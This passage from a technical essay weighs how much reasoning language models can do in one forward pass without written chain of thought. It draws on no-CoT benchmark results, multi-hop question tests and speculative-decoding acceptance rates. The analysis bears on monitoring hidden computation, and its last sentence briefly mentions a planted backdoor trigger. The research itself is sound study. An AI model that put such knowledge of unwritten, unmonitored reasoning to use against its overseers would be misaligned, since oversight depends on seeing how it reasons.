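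Written reasoning helps much more. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems, about twice as many as without it. This agrees with the large losses that He and colleagues measured when they erased open models' chains of thought.

An answer with several digits can take more than one token, so some of these answers needed a few passes rather than one.

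### Multi-step questions

Newer models can do much more before their first token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks in September 2026. The model was instructed to give its answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

Astra solved 77 percent of 897 competition problems, and nearly 90 percent with a count to 500 as filler. It also followed chains of up to ten lookups without error. It did worse on puzzles that people usually solve by trying possibilities, scoring 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic.

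The same post estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that Astra gets right half the time. The estimate is 2.5 hours based on the 31 benchmarks with short answers, but it falls to 19 minutes if ten imaginary benchmarks with long tasks are added and Astra is assumed to fail them all. The post's final estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, which is weak evidence because the result changes so much with invented data. The time horizon also measures human working time rather than the number of serial steps.

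Subramani wrote 24 questions, most of which require several facts in sequence, and compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city named its airport, and the questions differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
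| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 answers, so small differences mean little, but Astra clearly follows longer chains than Sol. Both models failed every attempt to decode a message from one example of the cipher.

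The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that when the models researchers have examined answer such questions in one pass, early layers identify the intermediate fact and later layers use it to find the answer. A model must therefore find each fact before it can find the next, so the number of layers limits how many facts a pass can connect.

Astra's advantage doesn't seem to come from much greater depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Press reports suggest that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly. Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do.

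Subramani suggests that repeating layers may still have an advantage when an early layer stores a fact and a much later layer determines that the model needs it. An ordinary pass can't return to the early layer, but a pass that repeats its layers gets another chance to look the fact up. Subramani also writes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to repeated layers. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct. If Pachocki's figure is right, though, models of similar depth can differ greatly in what they compute in one pass, and knowing a model's depth helps little in predicting its answer.

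### Drafting and checking

Much of the evidence on predictors that use less compute than the full model comes from speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster. A small draft model generates several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. One pass is enough because it gives the target's next-token probabilities at every position.

If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target gives it probability p, the method accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection it discards the remaining drafts. It then draws a replacement from the tokens that the target considers more likely than the draft does, in proportion to the difference. Here is an example with three possible tokens:

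| Token | Draft (q) | Target (p) | Smaller of the two | Target's excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The method always accepts A and B, and accepts C a third of the time. In the 20 percent of cases where it rejects the draft, it chooses A or B with equal probability. A therefore appears with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the same as if the target had generated the token alone.

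*LK Losses* (2026) shows that the acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, which is 0.8 here. Equivalently, *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives it as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. The acceptance rate is therefore a natural score for any predictor that uses less compute than the pass itself.

*REAL Loss* (2026) explains that the average number of accepted drafts is the probability that at least one is accepted, plus the probability that at least two are accepted, and so on. With four drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.8 at every position, that is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41, or about 2.36. The target model always adds one token, either a replacement for a rejected draft or the token after the last draft, so one pass of the target model yields about 3.36 tokens on average.

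Speculative decoding takes less time but more computation than running the target model alone. To produce those 3.36 tokens, the target processes five positions, about one and a half times as many as it would without drafts, and the draft model adds its own computation. The method is faster because, for a single user, fetching a large model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and one fetch now serves several tokens. The draft model by itself predicts the target's output with less computation, and the acceptance rate measures how good those predictions are.

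### Agreement between small and large models

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) measured acceptance on long chains of thought for the MATH-500 problems. The target model had 7 billion parameters and the draft model had 1.5 billion, so the draft model needed about a fifth of the computation per token. DeepSeek had trained both on the outputs of its much larger model R1.

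At the usual sampling settings, the acceptance rate was about 0.92 on the first 100 problems, excluding chains that got stuck in loops. With five tokens drafted per round, each pass of the large model yielded an average of 4.97 tokens out of a possible six. Within the same problem, the acceptance rate was about 0.01 higher in the second half of the chain than in the first.

The draft and target can share most of their probability and still have different most likely tokens. If the target gives two tokens 0.51 and 0.49 and the draft gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the acceptance rate is 0.98. In Meng's tests, raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, lowered the share of drafts that matched the target's most likely token from 0.92 to 0.84, while the acceptance rate fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

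The draft model's acceptance rate was at least 0.93 on numbers and mathematical operators and lowest, at 0.79, on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where a chain of reasoning may change direction. Training the draft model further with extra weight on these words didn't increase the number of tokens per pass.

*PARD-2* (2026) finds a related pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where acceptance rises with the target's confidence. A predictor can't use this directly to decide when to skip the full pass, because the target's confidence is an output of that pass. It would have to rely on its own confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

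These rates also depend on the target model correcting every mistake before the draft model continues. If each token had an independent 0.92 chance of acceptance, 100 drafted tokens in a row would all be accepted only about once in 4,000 attempts. A small model writing alone soon produces a different text, even if the target model would have accepted most of its individual tokens.

### Shallow, distilled and sparse models

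A predictor can also save work by running fewer layers. Early exit computes the output from an intermediate layer, while layer skipping omits some of the layers in between. Running 12 of 36 layers takes about a third of the work, whatever the input length.

The draft models tested in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how much a few layers can predict. Most have five layers, while their targets, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, have 36. When Qwen3-4B always chose its most likely token and checked up to eight positions at once, six types of draft model yielded 4.7 to 5.8 tokens per pass on the five more predictable benchmarks and 3.2 to 4.3 on the five less predictable ones.

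These draft models use vectors from inside the target, so the target has already done much of the computation they rely on in its full passes over the earlier text. The results therefore don't show that five layers alone could replace 36.

For Qwen3-8B, increasing the draft model from five layers to seven raised acceptance but slowed generation overall. The best five-layer design in that comparison produced 4.74 tokens per pass and ran 3.26 times as fast as the target model alone.

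Published comparisons can exaggerate such gains. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap between the fastest and slowest of four designs originally appeared to be 4.6 times the speed of the target model running alone. The gap shrank to 1.5 times that speed when Zhou and colleagues trained all four designs on the same data and ran them under the same conditions.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can match the larger one's benchmark score without giving the same answer to every question. Two models that each get 90 percent of questions right can disagree on up to 20 percent of them if their mistakes fall on different questions. So when Sheffield and colleagues calculate a model's depth, they don't accept a shallower distilled model with matching scores as a representation of the original.

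Meng's experiments show how much shared training matters. When a general-purpose model of the same size replaced the draft model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, the target model needed about 30 percent more passes for the same problems. The acceptance rate for words such as "wait" fell from 0.79 to 0.44.

The mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has 91 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for each token, because it runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer. Skipping the other 56 causes no error, since under the model's rules they have no influence on that token. But this doesn't let a predictor use less computation than the original pass, which already skips them.

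The same model has a calculated depth of 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automatic method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the mixture-of-experts model also has fewer layers (28 versus 48) and shorter vectors.

### Easy tokens and hard answers

High acceptance rates are consistent with some questions being hard to answer in a single pass. In a chain of thought, each token may need little work once the earlier ones are known, as with the running products of permutations. When a model has to answer at once, it must do all the work in very few tokens, and small models are much worse at predicting those tokens.

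In Greenblatt's results, Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of the competition problems without written reasoning and Haiku 3.5 solved 12.1 percent, so Haiku 3.5 can have matched at most 27 percent of Opus 4.5's correct answers. Subramani's question about the capital farthest down the Danube gives a similar limit. Astra answered it correctly 70 percent of the time and Sol never did, so the acceptance rate for Sol's whole answers could be at most about 0.3.

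Such cases are rare in ordinary text, so they barely affect an average over all tokens. A predictor with an acceptance rate of 0.99 could still miss the one token in a long answer that gives the result.

The evidence doesn't show that every hard token needs the full pass. On the words where Meng's draft model did worst, its probabilities still overlapped with the target's by 79 percent. Low agreement with one small model also doesn't rule out a better predictor of the same size, because the tests covered only particular small models.

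The measured savings are constant factors, such as the factor of about five between 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so they aren't material in the sense used here. To find a material saving, researchers would have to test increasingly large target models and see whether the draft model can stay small without losing agreement. Zhou and colleagues used only two target sizes, too few to show a trend.

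It is also unclear why a trained draft model agrees with its target, so the agreement may not hold on unfamiliar text. Meng cites an earlier study in which trained draft models lost nearly all their benefit after about 20,000 tokens. That study attributed the decline to training on much shorter texts. Meng's draft model was not trained to imitate this target, and its steady rates are consistent with that explanation. In speculative decoding, such failures only reduce speed, because the target checks every token. If a draft model replaced the target, its answers would go unchecked, and on a rare input such as a planted trigger it could give the ordinary answer while the target would have given another.
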